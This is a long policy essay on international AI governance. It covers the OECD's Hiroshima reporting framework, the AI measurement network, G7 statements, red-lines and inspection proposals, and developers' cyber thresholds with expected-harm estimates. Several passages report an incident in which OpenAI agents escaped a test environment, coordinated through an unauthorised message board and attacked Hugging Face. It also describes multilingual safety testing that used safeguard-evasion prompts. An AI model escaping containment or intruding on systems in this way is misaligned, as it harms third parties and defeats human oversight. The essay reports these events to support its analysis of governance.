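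- AI safety research
- work that advances human and global interests

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD then publishes the report in full.

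An organisation that commits to the code and files a report may appear on an OECD web page under the Hiroshima process's brand. The OECD can remove it, for instance if it learns that the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report. The OECD mentions no other penalty, and since its staff don't check the substance of reports, somebody else will usually have to find the problem. The OECD also warns that a listing does not certify compliance with the code. CSIS had hoped for a report that the EU would accept as evidence of compliance with European rules, but the OECD does not offer its reports as evidence of compliance even with the G7 code.

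### Who reports, and what version 2.0 changed

The first answers came out in April 2025. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives the number of companies as 19. The OECD analysed 20 submissions in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, though its page about the framework now gives the first-round total as 25. The companies that reported included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD, 2025), along with NTT, Fujitsu and Salesforce. That was a respectable share of the most important frontier AI companies for a voluntary scheme in its first months.

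Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) had tested it with organisations from seven countries and made it shorter and more structured. It now distinguishes between developers of models, developers of applications and deployers (organisations that use systems built by others), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Organisations can also refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing their methods themselves, and the new version adds material on AI agents. In its press release the OECD promised that participants would provide "comparable information on their AI practices".

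According to a Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), 31 reports had been published under the new version by 2 October 2026. Seven were from Japanese companies, the same number as in the first round. The total grew from 19 to 31 in eighteen months, more slowly than the pledges suggested. More than 50 organisations had promised in May to complete the new questionnaire, so at least 20 reports had yet to appear.

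The total is also a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers. The OECD designed version 2.0 particularly for small and medium enterprises, and its list of pledges from May includes a preparatory school and a Paris transport operator. The list also includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere, but not Anthropic or Google, which both reported in the first round. They may have reported since, but the scheme could keep growing for years while covering fewer of the companies that train the most capable models.

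### Can anyone compare the answers?

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the 20 first-round submissions, concedes that "comparability across reports is sometimes limited". One cause was the broad definition of advanced AI, which covered both frontier developers and small teams that connect an existing model to a document search. Another was the form of the questions. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed the "wide variance" between answers partly to the unstructured reporting tool. Hersey also noted that companies often named EU legislation as an influence on their approach. Any convergence in their practices may therefore owe as much to binding law as to the G7.

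Participants asked for structured answer options, separate tracks for different roles and a shared glossary. The OECD has acted on the first two. Its next review is due to include reports it received by 1 September 2026 and should be the first proper test of whether the changes worked.

Participants also "strongly object to the idea of ranking reports", arguing that a ranking would penalise honesty and discourage participation. They have a point, because a company that admits to a weakness in a voluntary report can easily look worse than one that keeps quiet. But it is hard to see how readers could compare reports properly without sometimes concluding that one developer is more careful than another. If the OECD shields participants from that conclusion, comparing the reports becomes much less useful.

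A deeper difficulty is that the OECD asks organisations about their policies and practices, while the example with the two institutes requires test results for a particular model. In the first round, developers of highly capable models reported having capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. This is useful, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have cyber thresholds, and the same model could cross one without crossing the other. Even if both companies described their practices accurately and in the same format, a government reading the reports would still not know how dangerous either company's latest model was.

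The reports also come from companies, and the OECD did not verify them, so they do not help a government that wants to rely on another government's assessment.

Climate policy offers the best precedent for starting this way. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies began by reporting emissions voluntarily and inconsistently. Researchers collected the disclosures they found, a task force issued common recommendations in 2017, and regulators later wrote these into mandatory standards. Britain made such reporting compulsory for listed companies, whose emissions then fell by about 8% compared with those of similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The paper places AI at the start of the same path and calls the G7's scheme an initial attempt at standardising disclosure, though still "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

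The precedent supports the view that comparable reporting can develop from a messy start. It is less encouraging about voluntary reporting, because the 8% came after reporting became mandatory. Climate reporting also had the advantage of a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, and no such unit exists for the risk of losing control of a model.

When companies choose which risks to write about, they also tend to pick the more familiar ones. Saeri and colleagues coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out developers that weren't publicly listed, including several of the most advanced, so the figures can't be treated as representative of frontier developers. They do suggest that a shared questionnaire has to ask about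 misalignment directly if readers are to compare answers on it.

### The network of testing institutes

Government institutes fit the argument better because they test models themselves. Britain and the United States both announced institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to connect such institutes. That November, ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the measurement network).

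The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs. Whatever the political reasons for the change, the name fits the comparability view, because members can share a science of measurement and leave each government to decide what counts as safe.

The network has tried joint testing several times. For its launch in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A larger exercise in 2025, led by Singapore, addressed language differences, which any comparison between countries has to deal with. Participants from eight countries and the EU tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around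 safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers scored the answers.

The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the reliability of the automated judge, compared with human reviewers, also varied by language. The second result matters more for comparability. If an automated judge is more reliable in one language than in another, two countries can run the same test and report the same score even though the safeguards performed differently. The institutes recommended translations adapted to local culture and clearer instructions for reviewers.

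That is a good argument for joint exercises, since no institute could have discovered the problem by testing in one language. But a government that wants to rely on foreign results would most like to know how often two institutes get the same score when they separately test the same model for the same dangerous capability. An exercise on translated prompts about crime and privacy does not measure this. Cyber and biological capabilities are also harder to compare, because results depend heavily on the conditions that testers set and because institutes may not want to publish the details of their tests.

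### From the May declaration to the October statement

The G7's digital ministers made comparability an explicit aim in Paris on 29 May 2026. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they promised to start discussions that would include the OECD and the measurement network. The aim was to make it easier to understand one another's approaches and to improve the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". They also praised the revised questionnaire as a way to make approaches to assessing and reporting risk more coherent.

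The ministers promised discussions about frameworks, meaning the procedures by which a company or government assesses risk. Two governments can understand each other's procedures perfectly and still produce results that can't be compared. The ministers also stated the aim in the same sentence as "promoting innovation and driving adoption of AI", in a declaration that called for a "pro-innovation approach" to risk. They mentioned design flaws, security vulnerabilities, and misuse for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons capabilities, but not loss of control.

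The ministers made more progress on a smaller matter, issuing a common vocabulary for degrees of AI openness. This matters because how a developer releases a model can change the risk a great deal, as the Kestrel example showed, and two governments cannot compare assessments of an "open" model if they mean different things by the word.

After the summer's incidents and warnings, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had talked to G7 counterparts about setting up an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026). The ministers met again online on 20 October, and this time France, which held the presidency, published a chair's statement devoted to frontier AI.

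According to 春夏冬, the statement covers unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, as well as misuse. Ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. The statement calls for G7 members to take a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. It also includes the option of a dedicated high-level group, which could coordinate the G7's work during a serious, fast-moving incident involving a frontier model. That work is currently spread over four channels, for digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs.

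Within five months the subject had moved from comparing frameworks to sharing information about incidents and perhaps convening officials in an emergency. That is a considerable step on paper, but the form of the text matters. Neither a declaration nor a chair's statement is legally binding, but they differ in who has endorsed them. *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that ministers adopted the May text as the meeting's outcome document. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) describes months of negotiations beforehand. The May text's sentences begin with "we", and any member can remind the others of what they approved.

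A chair's statement is the host's account of a discussion. The other governments need not approve each sentence, and can later say that a passage reflected someone else's opinion. The chair can therefore include ideas that would not survive a negotiation. In 2023, for example, the chair's summary at Bletchley mentioned capability thresholds, but the declaration did not. The passage on the high-level group is cautiously worded even for a chair's statement. Members had been able to "consider" several ways to strengthen coordination, including the group. Nobody agreed to create it, and the United States, which takes over the presidency in 2027, will have a large say in whether anyone pursues it.

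### What standards bodies could add

The October statement relies on existing organisations instead of proposing a new one. Besides the OECD and the measurement network, it names the international technical standards bodies ISO and IEC and their European counterparts ETSI and CEN-CENELEC. 春夏冬 points out that this suits Japan, which can bring a framework it already runs instead of competing to design and lead a new institution.

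Standards bodies could supply much of what the questionnaire lacks. A technical standard can specify what testers measure, how many attempts they make, which tools the model gets and how they report uncertainty. Other industries also have a way to establish trust in test results. ISO/IEC 17025 sets competence requirements for testing laboratories. National accreditation bodies inspect laboratories against it, and many recognise one another's decisions, so an exporter doesn't have to repeat every test in every country. Governments can keep different safety limits and still accept the same laboratory report.

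It is probably the best model for how comparable national assessments would work. Nothing like it exists yet for frontier AI, and other industries took a long time to build it. Standards bodies work by consensus and usually need years, while AI models change within months. They also risk standardising only the easier part. A risk management standard can establish that a company follows a procedure without establishing whether its model is dangerous.

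### When to stop

Like the common methods promised in Paris, comparable assessments can be criticized for not establishing when to stop. Defenders of either can reply that any later threshold will need a common test.

Supporters of comparable assessments can add that governments with the same results can no longer attribute different decisions to different evidence, and have to say how much risk they accept. Some might then bring their limits closer together. Even if they never do, each can apply its own limit with better information than it has now.

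Making assessments comparable is a good answer where shared limits are useful but not essential, and that depends on how the harm crosses borders. Mutual recognition works for cars and medical devices because a strict country can keep a product out, whatever its neighbours allow. A country could likewise block a model that people reach through a company's servers, at least for most users. It could do little about open weights released elsewhere, since anyone can copy them, and a criminal abroad can use the model against its citizens in any case. Its threshold would have no effect on a model that escapes control during training in another country's laboratory, before there is a product to block. For dangers of this kind, a government would benefit from good information about other countries' models, but it would also need some say over the limits those countries apply.

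## The case that voluntary declarations cannot produce shared thresholds

A government has a say in another country's limits only if that country agrees. Two groups doubt that voluntary declarations will ever lead to such agreements. One wants a binding international body with inspectors. The other thinks common thresholds would be a mistake even if governments could agree on them.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked countries to find ways of verifying what models can do and to "establish common standards" for testing, misuse and loss of control (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new structure of global governance.

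### Why a threshold might need inspectors

The first camp assumes that a threshold means something only if outsiders can check whether a model has crossed it. In the invented example from earlier, a model crosses the biological threshold if at least 15% of untrained volunteers succeed at a laboratory task with its help. Suppose a developer tests 100 volunteers and 15 succeed, but it then discovers that one of the 15 once took a chemistry course and excludes that person. The success rate falls to 14 out of 99, or 14.1%, which puts the model below the threshold. The exclusion may be fair, but nobody can judge that without seeing the raw results.

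The second premise is that developers and their home countries both have an incentive to judge doubtful cases as below the threshold. Crossing it can delay a developer by months, and its home country may fall behind a rival. Every doubtful case could be decided this way without anyone lying. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that a race prevents them from slowing down.

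The third premise is that voluntary texts give nobody a right of access, and this is true of every text signed since Bletchley. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Other governments could learn these details because the victim and the developer chose to publish them. Nothing in the G7 code or the summit declarations would have allowed a foreign government to send inspectors.

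The first premise is a little too strong. Once a model is on sale, outside researchers can repeat many of the tests, which may embarrass a developer that interpreted its results too generously. But they can't do this while a model is still in the laboratory, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

Several developers accept part of this argument. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) described plans by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three wanted independent testing before release and a single body that could certify developers and restrict access to dangerous models. They also wanted the United States to lead. Such a body would answer the first camp's complaint inside the United States, but other countries would still have to trust its results.

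### An agency, a chip treaty and red lines

The usual models for a binding regime are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges most countries to accept those checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the AI equivalents in some detail.

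An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether companies and data centres followed them, and help spread the benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept the agency's monitoring. Its members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country until the agency had found it compliant, just as members of the NPT may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries that fall short of IAEA safeguards.

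Belfield thinks this could work because so few firms make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries, whereas each item on the main nuclear export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, since chips go out of date within a few years.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, relies on trade more broadly. It calls for making a country's access to global markets depend on whether an international audit finds its AI rules good enough.

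The best-known campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups, CeSIA and The Future Society, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. They asked governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They want any treaty to include a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license and audit developers, and a technical body modelled on the IAEA could check the results.

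The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines, but its organisers give examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others are closer to capability thresholds. One would prohibit systems that can copy or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another covers agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws systematically faster than defenders can fix them.

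That last example is promising because people can measure how long a flaw takes to find and to fix. The word "significantly", however, leaves the same gap as "substantial" did in the G7 code, and making the text binding would not fill it. A treaty can give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory, but somebody still has to decide what counts as exceeding the threshold.

The organisers report that the same six subjects, including CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, came up at every workshop they held. This is encouraging, but governments had already named most of those dangers by 2024. In early December 2026, weeks before the deadline, they had not agreed on red lines of the kind the signatories wanted.

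### What the UN can and cannot do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of two new UN bodies for AI, has 40 members and, according to New India Abroad, aims to be to AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is to global warming. It has already been useful in one case, publishing a detailed account in September 2026 of how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board before attacking Hugging Face. The panel can give 193 countries the same description of a danger, and it could publish scientific advice on where thresholds might go. But it can't enter a laboratory or demand test results, and no country has to follow its advice.

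António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, to help align national rules (Axios, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes its opening session in September 2025 as mostly an opportunity for delegates to state their views. The organisers of the red lines campaign had hoped that the Dialogue's Geneva meeting in July 2026 would produce a document defining clear, verifiable red lines. Two months later, Guterres was still asking governments to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

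The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose obligations on every member. France, which chaired the September meeting, argued that AI fell within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. But the United States, like the other four permanent members, can veto a resolution. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Kratsios's warning that dialogue there "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

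Governments are interested in AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was not leading on AI but had not yet been shut out.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

At the Security Council, French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared the present to the dawn of the atomic age. Whether the comparison helps with thresholds depends on what inspectors would inspect.

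The IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material and backs them up with seals, cameras and inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that its inspectors have to establish that a country's declaration is both correct and complete. For AI, the closest thing to an enrichment plant is a large data centre. Belfield concedes that a trained model is intangible, but points out that training one is a physical process. He projected that by 2030 the largest training run could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce.

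Checking that a declaration is correct looks feasible. Belfield suggests that inspectors could examine randomly chosen chips to see whether anyone had tampered with their monitoring features. Suppose that someone has tampered with 1% of the chips in a very large data centre, and inspectors examine 300 at random. The chance that they miss every altered chip is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so they have about a 95% chance of catching the problem, without reading any of the company's data. Completeness is harder, because a data centre that nobody has declared isn't in the sample. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as a registry of who owns each chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal technical tools don't work yet, but argue that physical inspections can often substitute for them.

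All this measures only computation. An inspector who knows how many chips ran for how long can tell whether a developer crossed a compute threshold, but not whether the model can help someone build a weapon. The imaginary Kestrel was below its compute threshold and still broke into a defended network. An inspector could discover that ability only by testing the model, and most people who know how to run such tests work for the developers or for a few national institutes. An inventory would also show if uranium had been stolen, but not if a thief had copied a model's weights, because the original would still be there.

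The nuclear approach therefore best suits compute thresholds, the crudest kind. Belfield assumes that more computation will keep producing more capable models, and acknowledges that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if it stopped doing so.

The nuclear institutions also took a long time to build. The IAEA dates from 1957, and its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Countries signed the NPT in 1968, and the model agreement for inspections under it followed in the early 1970s. Belfield counts thirteen years from the agency's founding to that agreement. He expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years. At that rate, between 6 and 13 generations would appear before an AI agency reached the same stage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists this mismatch in speed as a common objection to an "IAEA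 for AI". Another is that governments lack the shared sense of danger that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

Even then, inspectors depend on the host country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA works by consent and can't enforce anything on its own. In September 2026, for example, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had been forced to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. Apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, it had done no verification on the ground there for more than six months, according to Anadolu's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

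Supporters of a binding body can take some comfort even from this case. Everyone knows that the inspectors are missing, because the rules require them to be there. Under a voluntary scheme, outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding something or has nothing to report. Grossi, however, told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in July 2026 that he opposed global control of AI.

### The case against having common thresholds

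The fullest statement of the other camp's view is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a speech Kratsios gave in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that governance has to serve the needs of particular people "and so it must be local". He described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and the first camp would agree that some of them are purely symbolic.

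Self-determination matters here because a risk threshold is partly a judgement about what a benefit is worth. A country with very few doctors might reasonably accept more risk from a model that can diagnose disease than a country with plenty of doctors would. If both have to use the same limit, at least one has to follow somebody else's judgement. Kratsios said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" keeps developing countries from participating fully in the AI economy.

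A second argument is that a common threshold would be set before the science is settled, and would then be hard to change. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has warned in the Washington Examiner against rigid rules that could "smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits. He was writing about American policy, but the point has more force for a treaty, because changing a treaty usually requires many governments to agree, whereas a legislature can correct a bad number in its next session. The numbers are far from settled. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposed extra safety measures for models trained with around 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a tenfold range, according to the Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026).

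Kratsios also said that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents". If the tests needed to satisfy a threshold cost $20 million, they would add 2% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but triple the cost of one that took $10 million. Belfield's answer is that a compute threshold exempts the smaller developer altogether. That works only for compute thresholds. Capability thresholds track danger more closely, but a cheap model can cross one, so a developer of any size may have to test for it.

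Open models raise a similar problem. A developer that has published its weights can't monitor every user or withdraw the model later, so a rule that requires either comes close to a ban. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to such models may undermine the safety that regulators are trying to protect. Kratsios promoted American open-source models in New Delhi for a different reason: other countries can adapt them to their own languages.

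He also used nuclear history as a warning about fear. He said nuclear power was for decades a foundation for abundance, "abandoned and left unrealized". The first camp thinks the system of inspections from those same decades is worth copying.

The Trump administration is willing to stop an AI model itself but objects to control by anyone else. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He repeated the point to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, while admitting that AI had "some bad elements", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Yet Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, recalled that the administration had stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos and that Trump had boasted of his regulatory power over AI companies.

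Cato objects to heavy control by any government, including its own. Londoño also criticised the White House in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (October 2026), he called a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies "in many ways a positive step". Cato might still worry about a threshold that Washington set alone, even if it satisfied Trump.

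### Too late or too early

The two camps disagree most basically about whether it is more dangerous to act too late or to make rules too early. A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a severe danger arrives before governments would otherwise have set a threshold, *L* the loss if it does, and *e* the chance that an early threshold would prevent that loss. Let *C* be the cost of an early threshold that turns out to be unnecessary. Setting one early is worthwhile if

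$$p \times e \times L > (1 - p) \times C$$

Suppose the loss would be 100 times as large as the harm from an unnecessary rule. A threshold that is certain to work is then worth having if *p* exceeds about 1%, and one with a 10% chance of working is worth having if *p* exceeds about 9%. If the loss is only twice as large as that harm, even a threshold that is certain to work is worth having only if *p* exceeds one in three.

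Most claims on both sides are about one of these quantities. When Amodei told the Security Council that AI could be a risk to "humanity as a whole", he was talking about *L*. Bengio's "real and imminent" is a claim about *p*, and so is Trump's description of the existential threat as a "hoax". Trump also thinks *C* is enormous, since he expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution". The argument over nuclear inspections is largely about *e*.

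The evidence has moved *p* more than the others. Kratsios's phrase "speculative risks" was easier to defend in February 2026 than after agents escaped from a test and attacked a real company that July. The attack doesn't establish the chance of a catastrophe, but it shows that one route to loss of control is real. The first camp also has the stronger argument about mistakes. Governments can loosen a threshold that is too strict, even if slowly, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied. The camp's weak point is *e*, because a treaty without the countries that train the most capable models would have little chance of preventing anything.

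### What defenders of voluntary agreements reply

Defenders of the declarations can reply to the first camp that a binding body needs earlier institutions and agreements to build on. Belfield's own plan has five stages. National institutes first test models, then connect in a network, and then governments develop common safeguards at the AI summits. Compliance monitoring comes fourth, and inspections of data centres come last. The first three stages need no treaty. A treaty written today might give inspectors a legal right to visit only data centres where nobody trains frontier models.

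Voluntary texts do bring in countries that would refuse a treaty. At the New Delhi summit where Kratsios rejected global governance, the United States signed the host's voluntary Delhi Declaration. China, the EU and every other G7 country signed it too, according to the Washington think tank Brookings.

Defenders can reply to the second camp that a declaration does almost none of the things that camp fears. It does not transfer any decision to a foreign official. Governments that agree on a figure at one summit can change it at the next, when the science has advanced. Small companies and developers of open models would face no new legal duty unless their own government created one.

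Both replies are reasonable, but they conflict. The second works because declarations don't bind anyone, which is what the first camp complains about. Defenders need declarations to be weak enough for the United States to sign but strong enough to lead to further progress.

The first two stages of Belfield's plan have largely happened, since institutes test models and belong to a network. For the third, he relied on the Seoul pledge, but governments let its target date pass without agreeing on any thresholds. So far, the defenders have been right about building institutions and the first camp about thresholds.

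## Whether risk can be measured well enough to set one threshold

Every argument so far assumes that someone could tell which models had crossed a common threshold. Anterola and colleagues tested that assumption in July 2026, in the paper that supplied the expected-harm formula for the Kestrel example. They took the thresholds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had written for cyber attacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and tried to turn them into a minimum for each risk that all three companies could share and outsiders could check. They found a usable test for cyber attacks and a formula for AI research, but could not justify any number for biological weapons.

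### The companies' cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two cyber levels. A model is High, the lower level, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", as the imaginary Kestrel did by breaking into a defended network unaided. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards have made the risk small enough, and it requires safeguards during development too for a Critical model.

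Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm is added compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI names no such comparison for cyber attacks. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having settled on an exact threshold or safeguards, which an earlier version of its policy had described as "not clear at present".

Companies keep changing these documents. The Google DeepMind wording dates from September 2025. In April 2026, the company added a note to an older announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) introducing "tracked capability levels" in certain areas. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, and Anterola and colleagues, writing later that month, still treated the company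 as having no cyber threshold. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as well. A government that copied any of these texts into an agreement might soon find that the company had changed it.

Two models from April 2026 show what the differences mean in practice. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and set up an access programme for vetted users. Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, by a wider margin, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the company could decide on precautions case by case.

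OpenAI's upper level, Critical, is even harder to compare, since neither of the other two companies has an equivalent. A critic of the April 2025 framework wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical level sounded "extremely high". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a model called Astra. On 1 September, less than a year and a half after the framework came out, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards. Reaching even the framework's highest level therefore obliges OpenAI to take further measures but does not oblige it to stop.

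OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts set the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and that it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This evidence is impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI decided that two were enough, which was probably wise, but a company more eager to release its model could have decided from the same results that two were not many. The Dukakis Institute makes a related complaint, that OpenAI wrote the threshold, designed the scale and did the assessing.

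Other developers' thresholds differ too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects cyber thresholds from across the industry. Amazon asks whether a moderately skilled person could use the model to find valuable new flaws. Magic, a smaller developer, asks among other things whether the model makes finding zero-days at least ten times cheaper for an expert. Meta describes outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but set no threshold.

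### Expected harm as a common unit

If one company writes about capabilities and another about harm, comparing them requires a way to convert one into the other, and Anterola and colleagues use money for this. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds, from phishing (about 80 million attempts a year in their model) to the strategic compromise of a whole country (12 attempts). They apply the formula from the Kestrel example to each kind, add up the results and multiply the total by an exposure factor, which doubled Kestrel's added harm once its weights were open.

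An invented example shows where two governments could part ways. Without AI, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some crime, 1% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so yearly harm is $100 million. A new model raises attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%. Yearly harm is now $300 million, and the model's share of it, in millions of dollars, is

$$15{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 1 - 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 1 = 200$$

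The figure of $200 million assumes that anyone can use the model. The developer offers it only to customers whose identity it has checked, and estimates that this cuts exposure to a quarter, which lowers the added harm to $50 million. Two states both have a limit of $100 million. The first accepts the developer's factor of 0.25 and approves the model. The second thinks that criminals will get access through shell companies and stolen accounts, so it uses a factor of 0.6, arrives at $120 million and objects. The states agree on the threshold, the formula and the model's abilities. They disagree only about whether the factor is above or below 0.5, and only the developer has the records that could settle it.

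The real inputs are rougher than these. For harm from cybercrime without AI, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from scaling up a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, then checking the result against global spending on cybersecurity. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth as much, since most victims of cybercrime never file a report there. The choice of figure matters a great deal because every result scales with the figure used.

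The table gives low, central and high estimates, in billions of dollars, of the yearly harm that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add.

| Who can use the model | Baseline of 100 | Baseline of 500 | Baseline of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Anyone, through a public API | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
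| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The developer's own staff only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, a number from the Californian and New York definitions of harm, although those definitions concern a single incident, not a yearly total. The figure for public access is far above $1 billion at every baseline, even if AI also helps defenders. If better defences prevented three quarters of the added phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime, the central figure would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

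The result for vetted users is much less certain. To get below $1 billion, access controls have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with a public API. In the table they cut it to about 0.5%. But the researchers acknowledge that the exposure factors are their own guesses, and if real controls allowed a little over three times as much exposure, the result would be above $1 billion. This is the same problem as in the invented disagreement, but here it has practical consequences, because developers are most likely to offer vetted access for their most dangerous cyber tools.

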